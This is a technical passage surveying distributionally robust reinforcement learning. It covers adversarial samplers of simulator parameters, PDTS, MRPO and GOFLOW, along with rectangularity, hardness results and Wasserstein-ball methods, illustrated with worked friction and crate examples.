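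Two theorems cover convergence. In the inner problem, the gap to the worst distribution in the set shrinks like 1/√K, where K is the number of updates. This bound doesn't account for updates getting stuck at a local maximum, which might happen with a real neural network. In the outer problem, if the loss is bounded and changes smoothly with the decision, the algorithm approaches a point where small changes to the decision no longer help much, though this point need not be the best decision.

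Wen and Yang tested the method on forecasts of the carbon intensity of electricity and on handwritten digits, not on reinforcement learning. Across 14 forecasting data sets from other years and regions, its mean squared error was 0.0163, compared with 0.0230 for a version of DRAGEN and 0.0450 for ordinary training. On digits, it classified 71.5% correctly, while DRAGEN classified 68.3% correctly using the same generative model. This suggests that the results depended on how the set was defined as well as on the quality of the model. The forecasting version took 1897 seconds to train with a diffusion model and 494 seconds with a simpler model, compared with 149 seconds for an ordinary KL method. In reinforcement learning, running the episodes needed to score each sample would add to the training time.

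*3D-Learning* (2026) uses the same kind of set to train forecasts that feed into decisions, again without a reinforcement learning test. The closest experiment with a learned policy is in *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Foffano, Russo and Proutiere, 2025), which steers a diffusion model towards trajectories with low returns to approximately optimize CVaR. It reports better robustness than existing robust methods on standard benchmarks. But the diffusion model generates the motion itself, so it risks producing a worst case that no physical robot could produce, as Abdullah and colleagues found with neural dynamics. If the model generated only values of ξ, the simulator would still compute the motion.

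## Training against a learned distribution of parameters

The policy can be trained on simulator parameters ξ drawn from a distribution that a second network, the sampler, outputs. The sampler learns to make parameters on which the policy does badly more likely, while a penalty keeps the distribution near p₀. It keeps its weights between policy updates, so it only has to adjust to the policy's changes, whereas a gradient search over ξ starts again after every update and usually ends at one vector.

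### A normalizing flow as the adversary

Wang, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Fast Adaptation from Adversarially Explicit Task Distribution Generation*, build the sampler from a normalizing flow. A flow draws a vector ξ⁰ from a simple distribution, here p₀ itself, and passes it through invertible functions g₁, …, g_M with adjustable weights φ. Each function stretches some regions of the parameter space and squeezes others, and the density changes accordingly:

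$$\ln q_\phi(\xi^M)=\ln p_0(\xi^0)-\sum_{i=1}^{M}\ln\left|\det\frac{\partial g_i}{\partial \xi^{i-1}}\right|$$

With one parameter, for example, a function that doubles all lengths halves the density. Many generative models produce samples without giving their density. A flow gives both, which makes the penalty easy to compute. In terms of returns, the objective is

$$\max_\pi\;\min_\phi\;\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim q_\phi}\big[J(\pi,\xi)\big]+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(p_0\,\|\,q_\phi)\Big\}$$

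Wang and colleagues start from a ball with a given radius but then fix λ, so the radius only adds a constant, which the program leaves out. They use the reverse divergence, which the program can keep small just by raising the average of ln q_φ over draws from p₀.

If the sampler could represent any distribution on the support of p₀, the solution for a fixed policy would be a formula. Setting the derivative with respect to each q(ξ) to zero gives

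$$q(\xi)=\frac{\lambda\,p_0(\xi)}{J(\xi)-\nu}$$

where the constant ν makes the probabilities add up to one. In the friction example, the fast controller returns 20, 80 and 100 on floors to which p₀ gives probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. At λ = 86, the formula gives 0.26, 0.28 and 0.46, the worst mix at this ball's break-even radius of 0.088. At λ = 10, it makes 88% of floors slippery. For the careful controller, λ = 86 makes only 12% slippery, so, as with a fixed Wasserstein penalty, the two policies face different radii unless the program adjusts λ.

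A flow is useful when ξ is continuous and hard values are rare, because it can generate those values directly, whereas most draws from p₀ would receive almost no weight. Representing a distribution over only three friction values does not require a network.

### How the sampler learns

The gradient of the expected return with respect to the sampler's weights is

$$\nabla_\phi\,\mathbb{E}_{q_\phi}[J]=\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim q_\phi}\big[(J(\xi)-b)\,\nabla_\phi\ln q_\phi(\xi)\big]$$

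This is the score-function estimator. Like Wen and Yang's update, it needs no derivatives with respect to ξ. The baseline b, the average return in the batch, again reduces noise without changing the expected gradient.

Suppose a batch contains one floor of each kind, with returns of 20 on the slippery floor and 80 and 100 on the other two. Subtracting the average return of 66.7 gives −46.7, 13.3 and 33.3, so a step that lowers the expected return raises the density at the slippery floor and lowers it at the other two. Without this baseline, the step would lower the density at all three floors, though least at the slippery one, and the right direction would emerge only after averaging over many batches.

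Training alternates between the two networks:

1. Draw a batch of parameter vectors from the flow.
2. Run the current policy at each vector and update the policy as usual.
3. After a set number of policy updates, use the latest returns to update the flow, adding the gradient of the penalty.
4. Return to step 1.

The sampler needs no episodes of its own, because step 3 reuses those from step 2.

Wang and colleagues prove a theorem on convergence to a local equilibrium, a point where small changes to the sampler's weights cannot lower the policy's performance and small changes to the policy's weights cannot raise it. They assume that the objective is twice differentiable with bounded second derivatives, and that both sets of weights lie in closed and bounded regions. They also require a quantity Δ, which depends on the two learning rates and the curvature at the equilibrium, to be below ½.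 Each round then multiplies the distance to the equilibrium by at most √Δ. The proof replaces the gradients with linear approximations, so it applies only once training is close to the equilibrium.

The condition on Δ looks impossible to meet. Δ is at least as large as a sum that includes (1 + γL)², where γ is the sampler's learning rate. That term alone exceeds 1, and the other terms cannot be negative at a point where the sampler has made the policy's performance as bad as it can. Alternating updates may well converge in practice, but this theorem gives no reason to expect it. The experiments also use networks with ReLU units, which are not twice differentiable.

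### Prediction tasks and control tasks

The experiments are in meta-learning, which trains a model to adapt to a new task from a few examples. Two of them vary physical parameters. Acrobot is a two-link pendulum whose link masses range from 0.4 to 1.6, and Pendulum has one link whose mass and length vary over the same range. The model sees ten transitions from an unknown system, recorded under random actions, and must predict others. The table gives the mean squared error on the worst half of the systems, averaged over five runs, with a uniform p₀. "Learned" is the distribution the flow had reached by the end of training.

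| Training objective | Acrobot, p₀ | Acrobot, learned | Pendulum, p₀ | Pendulum, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.336 | 0.341 | 0.799 | 0.845 |
| Minimax | 0.320 | 0.320 | 0.780 | 0.854 |
| CVaR | 0.303 | 0.325 | 0.744 | 0.808 |
| Flow | 0.298 | 0.306 | 0.733 | 0.778 |

The flow has the lowest error in every column, but testing on the learned distributions favours the model trained on them. Under p₀, its lead over CVaR is 0.005 and 0.011, about the size of the variation between runs. With a normal p₀, CVaR has a slightly lower error on Pendulum (0.685 against 0.694). Most of the improvement over average training therefore came from emphasizing hard systems, which CVaR also does, without a second network.

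An engineer could also inspect the flow's density before deciding what to measure more carefully. For Pendulum, the density was low at two corners of the range, where the pendulum was heavy and long or light and short, so those systems were easy to predict.

These are prediction tasks, in which a poor answer has no effect on what happens next. In the control tasks, a point robot and Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, had to reach a goal, exploring for 20 episodes and then updating their policy once. Wang and colleagues report better average and worst-half returns than with the other objectives. But they varied only the position of the goal, not the physics, and they set λ to zero, so the sampler could choose any distribution over the allowed positions rather than only those within a ball around p₀. These results support choosing goals adversarially, but they are not evidence about robustness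 to mass or friction within a stated radius.

### When the sampler collapses

A sampler with too weak a penalty can put nearly all its probability on a small part of the range. The policy then improves there but gets worse on the rest. Wang and colleagues measured this concentration on a third prediction task, fitting sine waves of unknown amplitude and phase. They compared the effective areas covered by the learned distribution and p₀ by taking the exponential of the difference in their entropies, which measure spread. With a normal p₀, the learned distribution covered 82% of p₀'s effective area at λ = 0.2, 44% at λ = 0.1 and 0.8% at λ = 0. With a uniform p₀ and λ = 0, the model did very badly when they tested it on p₀ again.

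The collapsed distribution lay along a diagonal of the allowed range, possibly because of the flow's last layer. This layer rescales each batch so that the lowest and highest values of every parameter land on the limits of the range. A sampler that loses variety therefore produces a line across the range instead of a point. The rescaling also prevents the sampler from concentrating any batch in one corner.

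The penalty only reduces the problem. Wang and colleagues warn that the sampler probably still misses other difficult combinations. A flow that has settled on slippery floors with heavy loads rarely draws grippy floors with light ones, so it gets little information about whether the policy has become bad at those. Some of each batch should therefore still come from p₀, to check both the sampler and the policy.

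### Predicting which parameters will be hard

Qu and colleagues select difficult simulators with posterior and diversity synergized task sampling (PDTS), which leaves p₀ unchanged. PDTS uses the predictor from *Model Predictive Task Sampling for Efficient and Robust Adaptation* (MPTS; Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025). A small network summarizes the latest batch of parameter vectors and their returns in a random code z, then predicts the return at any other ξ from ξ and z. This works because one update changes the policy only slightly, so the parameters that were hard before the update are mostly still hard after it.

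If the next batch has room for B parameter vectors, the program draws a larger number B̂ from p₀, predicts the return at each, and simulates only B of them. Taking the B lowest predictions is approximately CVaR training on the worst fraction

$$\alpha=\frac{B}{\hat B}$$

PDTS uses B̂ = 64B, which makes α about 1.6%. At that α, EPOpt would discard 63 of every 64 episodes, so it would have to run 1024 episodes to train on 16, whereas PDTS runs 16.

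Simply taking the lowest predictions has the same weakness as a collapsing flow. Qu and colleagues prove that if difficulty has a single peak, the chosen vectors crowd ever closer to it as B̂ grows. MPTS broke down in this way on a Walker2D task with only eight candidates per place. PDTS therefore adds a reward for variety and chooses the batch that maximizes

$$-\sum_{i}\hat J(\xi_i)+c\sum_{i,j}\lVert\xi_i-\xi_j\rVert^2$$

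where Ĵ is the predicted return and c sets the weight on variety. Finding the exact maximum is NP-hard, but simple approximate algorithms are good enough. The squared distances depend on the units of each parameter, as a ground metric does. For a single parameter their sum is largest with half the batch at each end of the range, so the term prevents crowding without ensuring that the middle gets any episodes.

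PDTS also changes how MPTS handles uncertainty. MPTS averages several predictions for each candidate and adds a bonus where they differ, with weights that need tuning. PDTS draws one code z and treats the resulting predictions as true. Where the predictor is uncertain, its predictions vary from one iteration to the next, so every uncertain region is sometimes predicted to be hard and gets simulated.

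In tests with seven random seeds each, PDTS outperformed domain randomization on LunarLander, a spacecraft-landing game, and on two robot-arm tasks, Pusher and ErgoReacher. Its average return over the worst tenth of parameter values was 73% higher on LunarLander and at least 8% higher on the other two. It matched domain randomization's best average return with 2.4 times fewer training steps on Pusher and 1.3 times fewer on LunarLander. LunarLander's parameter ranged from 4 to 20 in training, and the PDTS policy also lost the least performance when tested outside that range, between 1 and 4 and between 20 and 23.

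Qu and colleagues varied HalfCheetah's mass and compared methods that let the policy adapt. The average return over the worst 5% of masses was 1296 for PDTS, 1209 for MPTS and 1118 for ordinary sampling. This is better evidence for physical robustness than the flow's navigation tests. In two further tasks with camera images, one varying the lighting and the other the goal, the correlation between predicted and actual returns was above 0.5, which is enough for a rough ranking.

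The method assumes that returns change smoothly with ξ, so a robot that falls only in a narrow band of frictions may look safe until a draw lands in that band. Because of the variety term and prediction errors, 1.6% is only a nominal level. Qu and colleagues describe the result as nearly worst-case optimization, with no robust value at a known radius. *Bridging Risk Approximation Gaps in Model Predictive Task Sampling via In-Context Modeling* (2026) continues this work by trying to make the predictions more accurate.

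### A bound that links the average and the worst case

An earlier method chooses training parameters without a second network. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Monotonic Robust Policy Optimization with Model Discrepancy*, wanted to improve the average and the worst case together. Let ξ_w be the worst parameter value for the current policy and r_max the largest reward per step. For any sampling distribution q, they prove that

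$$J(\pi,\xi_w)\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim q}[J(\pi,\xi)]-\frac{2\gamma\,r_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim q}\big[\epsilon(\xi_w,\xi)\big]$$

Here ε(ξ_w, ξ) is the expected total variation distance between the simulator's next-state distributions at ξ_w and ξ, taken at the time step where it is largest. The full bound has another term that penalizes large changes to the policy. Since the inequality holds for every q, one can choose q to make the right-hand side large, which favours parameters where the return is high or the dynamics resemble those at ξ_w.

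As a number, the bound is nearly useless. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the coefficient is 19,800, while no return can exceed 100. Jiang and colleagues replace the coefficient with a setting κ and the difference in dynamics with the distance between parameter vectors. Their algorithm, MRPO, draws 100 vectors per iteration, runs one episode at each, and scores each vector by

$$J(\xi)-\kappa\,\lVert\xi-\xi_w\rVert$$

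It then updates the policy with PPO on every episode whose score is at least that of the worst one.

For the fast controller, the worst floor has friction 0.4 and a score of 20. With κ = 150, a floor with friction 0.7 scores 80 − 45 = 35 and stays in the batch, while a floor with friction 1.0 scores 100 − 90 = 10 and drops out. A floor stays if its return exceeds the worst floor's by at least κ per unit of distance. Under an order-1 Wasserstein penalty with λ = κ, the same comparison determines whether a floor's probability moves to the worst floor. MRPO instead trains on the floor unchanged, so some good conditions remain in the training data.

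With several parameters, the bad values can lie far apart, so the experiments used the worst tenth of the parameter vectors instead of the single worst one. The table shows results from four training runs, with the average return before the slash and the average over the worst tenth after it.

| Task | Domain randomization | EPOpt | MRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2D | 2305 / 1705 | 1213 / 1069 | 2065 / 1878 |
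| Hopper | 2250 / 1254 | 1903 / 1440 | 2257 / 2048 |
| HalfCheetah | 2970 / 1883 | 1810 / 1279 | 2537 / 2167 |
| Double pendulum | 8253 / 1355 | 9222 / 5450 | 9185 / 5137 |

The experiments varied density and friction for Hopper, Walker2D and HalfCheetah, and the lengths of the two poles for the pendulum. On Hopper, MRPO raises returns in the lower tail by more than 60% over domain randomization, with no loss in average return. On Walker2D and HalfCheetah, it also improves the lower tail, but its average return is 10 to 15% lower.

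EPOpt does surprisingly poorly on those two robots, performing worse than domain randomization even on the worst tenth. It had only ten episodes per update here, compared with 24 in the original Hopper experiments of Rajeswaran and colleagues, so part of MRPO's advantage may come from training on more data.

Jiang and colleagues also prove that the worst-case return never falls from one iteration to the next, but they assume that the worst returns before and after an update are similar. The guarantee depends heavily on this assumption, because each update improves the policy only a little, and an equally small loss on some other floor could cancel the gain.

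### GOFLOW: a similar flow with the opposite aim

Curtis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-based Domain Randomization for Learning and Sequencing Robotic Skills*, also train a normalizing flow over simulator parameters alongside a policy. Their method, GOFLOW, maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim q}\big[J(\pi,\xi)\big]+\eta\,H(q)-\omega\,\mathrm{KL}(q_{\text{old}}\,\|\,q)$$

over both the policy and the sampler. H(q) is the entropy of the sampler's distribution, η and ω are fixed weights, and q_old is the distribution before the latest update. The last term only prevents sudden changes. Nothing ties q to a nominal distribution.

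The crucial difference is the sign of the first term. Without the last term, the best q for a fixed policy is proportional to exp(J/η), whereas the worst distribution in a KL ball is proportional to p₀·exp(−J/β). If the three frictions have equal nominal probabilities and η and β are both 64, GOFLOW's distribution for the fast controller has 14% slippery floors and the KL ball's has 60%. GOFLOW is designed to find the widest range of conditions that the policy can handle, whereas the KL ball is used to find the conditions that reduce its return most. A high value of GOFLOW's objective therefore gives no lower bound on the return under other distributions.

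GOFLOW is meant for parameter ranges so wide that no policy could succeed everywhere. Curtis and colleagues argue that adversarial methods usually assume every environment is solvable. If a floor is so slippery that every policy earns zero return, an adversary gives it as much probability as the penalty allows, and the policy learns nothing from those episodes. Rewarding the sampler for high returns steers it away from such floors. But returns are also low where the policy needs more practice, and only the entropy term in the objective distinguishes the two cases.

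To avoid collapse, Curtis and colleagues estimate the return and entropy terms from parameters drawn uniformly over the whole range and weighted by the flow's density. Training can then move probability back to regions where the flow has little left. This sampling requires extra episodes, and with many parameters, few uniform draws would land where the flow has most of its probability.

The tests measured coverage, the share of the parameter range in which a policy's return exceeds a threshold. For a quadruped whose body mass ranged from 0 to 200 kg, coverage was 27.5% with GOFLOW and 1.2% with uniform randomization. For a humanoid, it was 27.4% with GOFLOW and 19.5% with uniform randomization. The average of the worst tenth of returns was higher with GOFLOW on three tasks but lower on the quadruped, the humanoid and Ant (198 against 362 on Ant). One would expect such drops from a method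 that may sacrifice performance in the worst conditions.

On a real Franka arm that had to insert a gear held slightly off-centre, GOFLOW succeeded in nine of ten trials and uniform randomization in six of ten. With so few trials, a difference of that size could easily be chance. Curtis and colleagues also used the trained flow to decide when the arm should act. If the estimated position of the gear was too uncertain to lie within the region the flow had learned, the arm first moved its camera closer.

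GOFLOW's objective suits an engineer whose robot can refuse a job or measure again, and who wants to know where the policy works. It is unsuitable when the policy must work on every floor in a building, including the worst ones.

### Choosing a training algorithm

None of these works compares reweighting, gradient search and a learned sampler on the same physical task, so any choice among them has to be based on how the algorithms work and on separate experiments.

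| | Reweighting draws from p₀ | Gradient steps on ξ | Adversarial flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many parameters | Easy to run, but rare bad combinations may not appear | Tested with up to 21 | Tested with two |
| Episodes beyond those used for training | Many, unless a predictor selects the draws | A new search for each policy update | None |
| Main instability | Few effective samples | Local minima, jumps at contacts | Collapse, two networks changing at once |
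| Radius | Set directly | Set directly for an ellipsoid around one guess | Set only if λ adapts |

Reweighting depends more on the probability of the bad region under p₀ than on the number of parameters. A region with probability 1% takes about 300 draws to appear at least once with 95% confidence, whether ξ has two parameters or twenty. Distributions in a KL ball of ordinary size put little weight on far rarer combinations, so missing them does little harm unless the returns there are disastrous.

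Reweighting is the best starting point when the simulator is fast and runs thousands of copies in parallel. It needs no second network, its inner problem has one unknown, and the radius has its intended meaning. When each episode takes a lot of computation, as with camera images or detailed contact models, a predictor like the one in PDTS avoids most of the wasted simulation but makes the objective less exact.

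Gradient steps are more attractive when there are many parameters and the nominal distribution is a single best guess, because reweighting a single point has no effect. Estimating the gradient from differences in return takes one more episode than there are parameters, so 12 episodes for Hopper's 11 parameters, and several times as many if returns are noisy. The search has to repeat this estimate at every step.

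An adversarial flow is most useful for a few continuous parameters whose bad combinations form an irregular region that the engineer wants to see. Even then, CVaR is worth running first, because it came within a few per cent of the flow under p₀ in the prediction tests.

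## Choosing the worst case at every time step

In most of the theory of distributionally robust reinforcement learning, every state and action has its own ball of next-state distributions, and the worst case is chosen again from these balls at each time step. Theorists use this arrangement because it permits dynamic programming, which works out the best actions one step at a time, backwards from the end of an episode. But a robot's mass does not change from step to step, so a policy trained this way may be more cautious than it needs to be.

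### One robust update

Let 𝒫(s, a) be the ball of next-state distributions for state s and action a. The whole set of models is rectangular if it contains every combination of one distribution from each ball. Take a robot in state s at time t that chooses action a. Its worst-case return from then on is the minimum, over the next-state distribution P and all later distributions, of

$$r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s')\,U(s')$$

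where U(s′) is the return from s′ onwards, which depends on the later distributions. The weights P(s′) are never negative, so the sum is lowest when every U(s′) is as low as possible. In a rectangular set all of them can be lowest at once, because the worst choice in one state does not restrict the choice in any other. The minimum over later distributions therefore moves inside the sum and turns U(s′) into the robust value of s′. Taking the best action gives the robust Bellman equation:

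$$V_t(s)=\max_a\;\min_{P\in\mathcal P(s,a)}\Big\{r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s')\,V_{t+1}(s')\Big\}$$

Suppose being upright at the next step is worth 100 and having fallen is worth 0, with no discounting. A quick step earns 5 and has a 4% chance of a fall, while a slow step earns 1 and has a 1% chance. The nominal values are 101 for the quick step and 100 for the slow step, so the quick step is better. A KL ball of radius 0.02 allows fall probabilities of up to 8.5% and 3.6%, respectively. The robust values are then 96.5 and 97.4, so the slow step is better.

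Each such update is a small inner problem in which the next state replaces ξ and V replaces J, so the dual formulas for KL and Wasserstein balls apply directly. *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* notes that the standard algorithms, value iteration and policy iteration, extend to rectangular sets.

### Why a shared parameter breaks it

If the friction coefficient is fixed for the whole episode, the coefficient that gives one state its lowest value may give another its highest. In that case, no single coefficient minimizes U(s′) for every s′, so the minimum cannot be moved inside the sum.

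The crate example shows the problem with choosing the worst case at every time step. The probability of a slippery floor can be anything from 0.2 to 0.8. Dynamic programming starts at the mark, where the trip ends. Sliding there returns 0 on a slippery floor and 140 on a grippy one, so its worst-case expected return is 0.2·140 = 28, when the probability of a grippy floor is only 0.2. Carrying returns 30 on any floor, so the update picks carrying. It also picks carrying in the aisle, for a total return of 60.

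When friction is drawn once per episode, the best plan for a robot that ignores what it learns in the aisle is to slide all the way, which has a robust value of 76. Carrying still scores higher than sliding, by 30 to 28, when the mark is considered alone. But sliding down the aisle and then carrying has a robust value of only 42, because that plan does badly on grippy floors. The right action at the mark depends on what the robot did in the aisle, which an update that only looks forward cannot take into account.

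However, choosing the worst case separately at each stage lowers the robust value from 76 to 40 for a robot that slides all the way, because it guards against floors whose friction changes between the aisle and the mark. If the robot made ten such trips in an episode, the robust value would fall by 360 points.

A radius chosen for the distribution of ξ also allows much more change when it is applied at every time step. Changing the distribution of ξ by a KL divergence of r changes the distribution of trajectories by at most r, however long the episode is. Per-step changes add up, because by the chain rule the KL divergence between two trajectory distributions is the sum of the expected divergences at each step. A per-step radius of 0.001 therefore allows a total divergence of up to 1 over a 1000-step Hopper episode. If an engineer measured 20 floors, set a radius of 0.096 and used it at every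 step of such an episode, they would be protecting against a total divergence of up to 96, far more than sampling error would produce.

Choosing the worst case separately at each step is reasonable for wind gusts, uneven ground or a delay that varies with network traffic. *Rectangularity and duality of distributionally robust Markov Decision Processes* (Li and Shapiro, 2023) distinguishes a static formulation from one that treats the problem as a game over time, and examines how rectangularity connects the two.

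### How hard the general problem is

Without rectangularity, even evaluating a fixed policy can be intractable. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) proved that it is strongly NP-hard to decide whether a policy's worst-case value over a general polyhedral set of models exceeds a given number. *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets* (2023) states that, as a result, no algorithm can get within ε of the worst-case value in time polynomial in the problem size and log(1/ε) unless P = NP.

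The proof, as *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) describes it, uses a problem with a single action, so there are no decisions to make. The problem has a ladder of states and a vector ξ of numbers between 0 and 1 that sets the transition probabilities, subject to several linear constraints. A very large reward raises the return when ξ takes intermediate values, so finding the worst ξ amounts to choosing 0 or 1 for each component under the constraints. This is integer programming, a standard NP-hard problem, but it becomes easy when the only constraint is a cap on the sum of the components. The theorem therefore shows that no method can handle all non-rectangular sets efficiently unless P = NP, but not that every ball is hard.

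A problem can be hard even when it has few shared factors. Some models build all transition probabilities from r factors that vary independently, and the original papers on them reported efficient algorithms, but Grand-Clément proves that evaluating a policy is NP-hard in general even for r = 1. Under extra assumptions the problem becomes tractable, but also equivalent to an ordinary rectangular problem with r added states. Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024), in *Tractable Robust Markov Decision Processes*, similarly find that non-rectangular models more broadly are tractable only under additional assumptions, which make them equivalent to rectangular ones.

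How hard the problem is to solve also depends on what the opponent knows when it chooses the parameters. *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice* (2012) studies uncertainty that is coupled across states. It finds the problem hard when the opponent fixes all the parameters in advance, but tractable when the opponent can adapt during the episode. A mass or friction that stays constant throughout the episode is an example of the hard case.

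A program can still evaluate a policy over a KL ball around a few hundred sampled values of ξ, where the inner problem has only one unknown. Searching a continuous space of many parameters is hard, and so is choosing the policy, even without a KL ball. Steimle, Ahluwalia and colleagues (2021), in *Decomposition Methods for Solving Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Models*, look for one policy that maximizes a weighted average over several models. This is domain randomization with a finite list of parameter values, and finding the exact optimum is NP-hard.

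### Xu and Mannor's distributions over parameters

*Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Xu and Mannor, 2010) was an early attempt to put probabilities on the parameters and still use dynamic programming. The uncertain parameters are the transition probabilities and rewards themselves. The modeller supplies nested sets for them, each with a confidence level, and the policy maximizes expected return under the worst distribution consistent with those levels. Xu and Mannor show that this reduces to an ordinary robust problem, solvable in polynomial time under mild technical conditions.

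*Distributionally Robust Counterpart in Markov Decision Processes* (Yu and Xu, 2015) restates the conditions. For a finite episode, the main ones are that the parameters of different states are independent and that the robot visits each state at most once. If the robot can return to a state, the model treats the second visit as a visit to a new state with its own parameters.

These conditions imply that a policy's expected return depends only on the average of the parameters. This is because the probability of a path is a product of transition probabilities, one for each state along it, and the expectation of a product of independent quantities is the product of their expectations. The worst distribution therefore affects the expected return only through its mean, so the problem becomes an ordinary robust problem over the set of possible means.

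Suppose an engineer is sure that the chance of slipping on a tile is between 5% and 50%, and at least 60% confident that it is between 10% and 20%. The mean chance of slipping is then at most 0.6·20% + 0.4·50% = 32% and at least 0.6·10% + 0.4·5% = 8%, so the robust Bellman update uses the range from 8% to 32%. A method that ignored the confidence level would have to plan for a 50% chance.

Yu and Xu extend the approach to sets that do not overlap and to constraints on quantities such as the mean and covariance. Sets that do not overlap can describe a parameter likely to be near one of two separate values. In simulations of machine replacement and path planning, their method outperformed the nominal approach, the robust approach, and Xu and Mannor's original method.

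Simulator parameters violate the assumption that states are independent, and the resulting error can go in either direction. Suppose a robot must cross two strips of floor. On a slippery floor, it always crosses the first strip and has a 50% chance of crossing the second. On a grippy floor, it has a 50% chance at the first and always crosses the second. On either floor, it crosses both strips with probability 50%. If the two kinds of floor are equally likely, the average chance is 75% at each strip, and the independent model gives 0.75² = 56%. This model is therefore too optimistic at radius zero. With a total variation ball at each strip, its robust value falls to 50% at a radius of about 0.09 and is too pessimistic beyond that. A rectangular method is guaranteed not to be too optimistic only if its sets include every fixed friction that the engineer wants to cover.

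Yu and Xu say that a model with parameters fixed for the whole episode is attractive for statistical reasons but hard to solve, so they let the parameters take a new value at each visit.

### Wasserstein balls around disturbances

Yang (2018), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Stochastic Control*, applies dynamic programming to systems with continuous states, where the next state depends on the current state, the control input and a random disturbance w. The controller's designer has N recorded disturbances. The ambiguity set is a Wasserstein ball around them, and the worst distribution can change at every step. Yang uses costs, so the robust update is

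$$(Tv)(x)=\min_u\;\max_{\mu}\;\Big\{c(x,u)+\alpha\,\mathbb E_{w\sim\mu}\big[v(f(x,u,w))\big]\Big\}$$

where f gives the next state, c is the cost, α the discount factor and μ any distribution in the ball. Under standard continuity and growth conditions, Yang proves that each update brings any two cost estimates closer together by a fixed factor. For bounded costs this factor can be α itself. At α = 0.95, about 90 updates then cut the initial error to a hundredth. An optimal policy exists that depends only on the current state and needs no randomness.

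If the radius is large enough for the ball to contain the true distribution of disturbances with 95% confidence, the resulting bound on the cost holds over the whole infinite horizon with 95% confidence. The confidence does not fall as steps accumulate because the same unknown distribution generates every disturbance, so if the ball contains it at one step, it contains it at every step.

Yang demonstrates the method on an investment problem and on frequency control in a power system. Both have new disturbances at each step, which suits the model. Treating friction as such a disturbance would prepare a robot for slippery patches on an otherwise ordinary floor. An entirely slippery floor would almost never occur in the nominal model, because that would take hundreds of independent low-friction draws in a row.

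Yang's update minimizes over controls at every state, which is impractical for a large robot. *Policy Gradient Learning for Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes under Wasserstein Ambiguity* (Hafsi, Mekkaoui and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the weights of a policy instead. Each state-action pair has a Wasserstein ball of the same radius around its nominal next-state distribution, and episodes have a fixed length.

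Changing the policy can change which distribution is worst. If the worst one is unique, the program can still hold it fixed while computing the gradient, as with reweighted parameters. But at a tie, the robust value has a kink. Suppose two distributions are equally bad, and that as some policy weight increases, the value under the first rises at a rate of 3 and the value under the second falls at a rate of 1. The robust value is the lower of the two, so it falls at a rate of 1 if the weight increases and at a rate of 3 if it decreases. The policy is therefore already at a local maximum. A program that used only the first distribution would increase the weight and make the policy worse.

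Hafsi and colleagues prove that the robust value's rate of change in any policy direction is the lowest expected rate among the worst distributions, and they compute it backwards through the episode. With finitely many states and actions, a transport linear program gives the set of worst distributions, and the recursion is exact. They use the recursion to build an ascent method in which every step improves the robust value. The method's limit points are policies that no small change improves to first order, but these need not be globally best.

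On small problems that exact robust dynamic programming can solve, the method's policies were close to optimal. Leaving out part of the backward recursion made them less accurate. Hafsi and colleagues also tried a neural network version on a continuous control task. But the theory for continuous spaces requires further stability conditions, and a simple gradient formula requires a unique worst case.

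### Planning with an ensemble of learned models

A ball over whole models keeps the dynamics fixed within an episode. *Distributional Robustness and Regularization in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) defines the robust value this way, as the worst expected return over distributions of transition models, and *DR-PETS* (Jesawada, Acernese and colleagues, 2025) applies this definition to planning. DR-PETS extends PETS, which trains several neural networks to predict a robot's motion and, at each step, searches for the action sequence with the best average predicted return. The networks serve as sampled values of ξ.

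DR-PETS puts an order-2 Wasserstein ball of radius ε around the B networks, with equal weight on each. It then replaces each network's predicted return $J_b$ by a straight-line approximation. The worst case moves each model against the gradient of its return, and the robust value becomes

$$\frac1B\sum_{b=1}^{B}J_b-\varepsilon\,\Big(\frac1B\sum_{b=1}^{B}\lVert\nabla J_b\rVert^2\Big)^{1/2}$$

where the gradient measures how fast the return changes as the model changes. If one plan has an average return of 90 and a root-mean-square gradient of 40, and another has 86 and 10, then at ε = 0.2 they score 82 and 84. The planner picks the second because its return depends less on details of the model.

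Jesawada and colleagues trained five networks on a 1 kg pendulum and tested their planner, DR-PETS, at masses from 0.5 to 1.5 kg. They call the difference from PETS "marginal", with a slight gain above 1 kg. After training on a cart and pole with a 0.5 m pole, both methods deteriorated sharply at pole lengths beyond 0.6 m, but DR-PETS lost return more gradually and varied less between runs. Their claim that the method certifies robustness holds only for radii so small that the straight-line approximation is accurate, and their tests don't connect the radius to a range of masses or pole lengths. They also didn't compare DR-PETS with an ensemble trained on varied parameters.

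### A ball around the robot's own belief

Dynamic programming can handle a hidden fixed parameter if the state includes the robot's belief about it. The robot updates its belief by Bayes' rule after each step, and the best action depends only on the physical state and the belief. This approach assumes a single known prior. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Group Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchical Latent Variables*, add robustness by putting a total variation ball around the current belief at every step. They assume that the worst belief at one step does not restrict the worst belief at the next. This is rectangularity applied to beliefs, and it gives a Bellman equation whose updates converge.

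The robot's error about a constant parameter may change at every step, so a per-step worst case is more natural for this error than for friction that changes between the aisle and the mark. It still allows too much variation when the errors share one cause, since a faulty sensor model would bias the robot's belief in the same direction throughout the episode.

This method holds a belief over groups of tasks. For example, each group might correspond to a failed joint of a HalfCheetah, with the torso mass varying within the group. Grouping limits how far the worst case can lower the expected return. Suppose a policy returns 100 and 60 on the two tasks in one group, and 50 and 10 on those in another, with equal weights within each group. Moving a probability of 0.1 from the first group to the second lowers the expected return by 0.1·(80 − 30) = 5 points. Moving it between individual tasks can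 lower the return by 0.1·(100 − 10) = 9. Xu, Huang and colleagues prove that for the same radius, the group version never has a lower robust value than the ungrouped one. A higher robust value does not mean a better policy, because the group version guards against fewer errors. It does not protect against a wrong estimate of how often a heavy torso occurs within a group.

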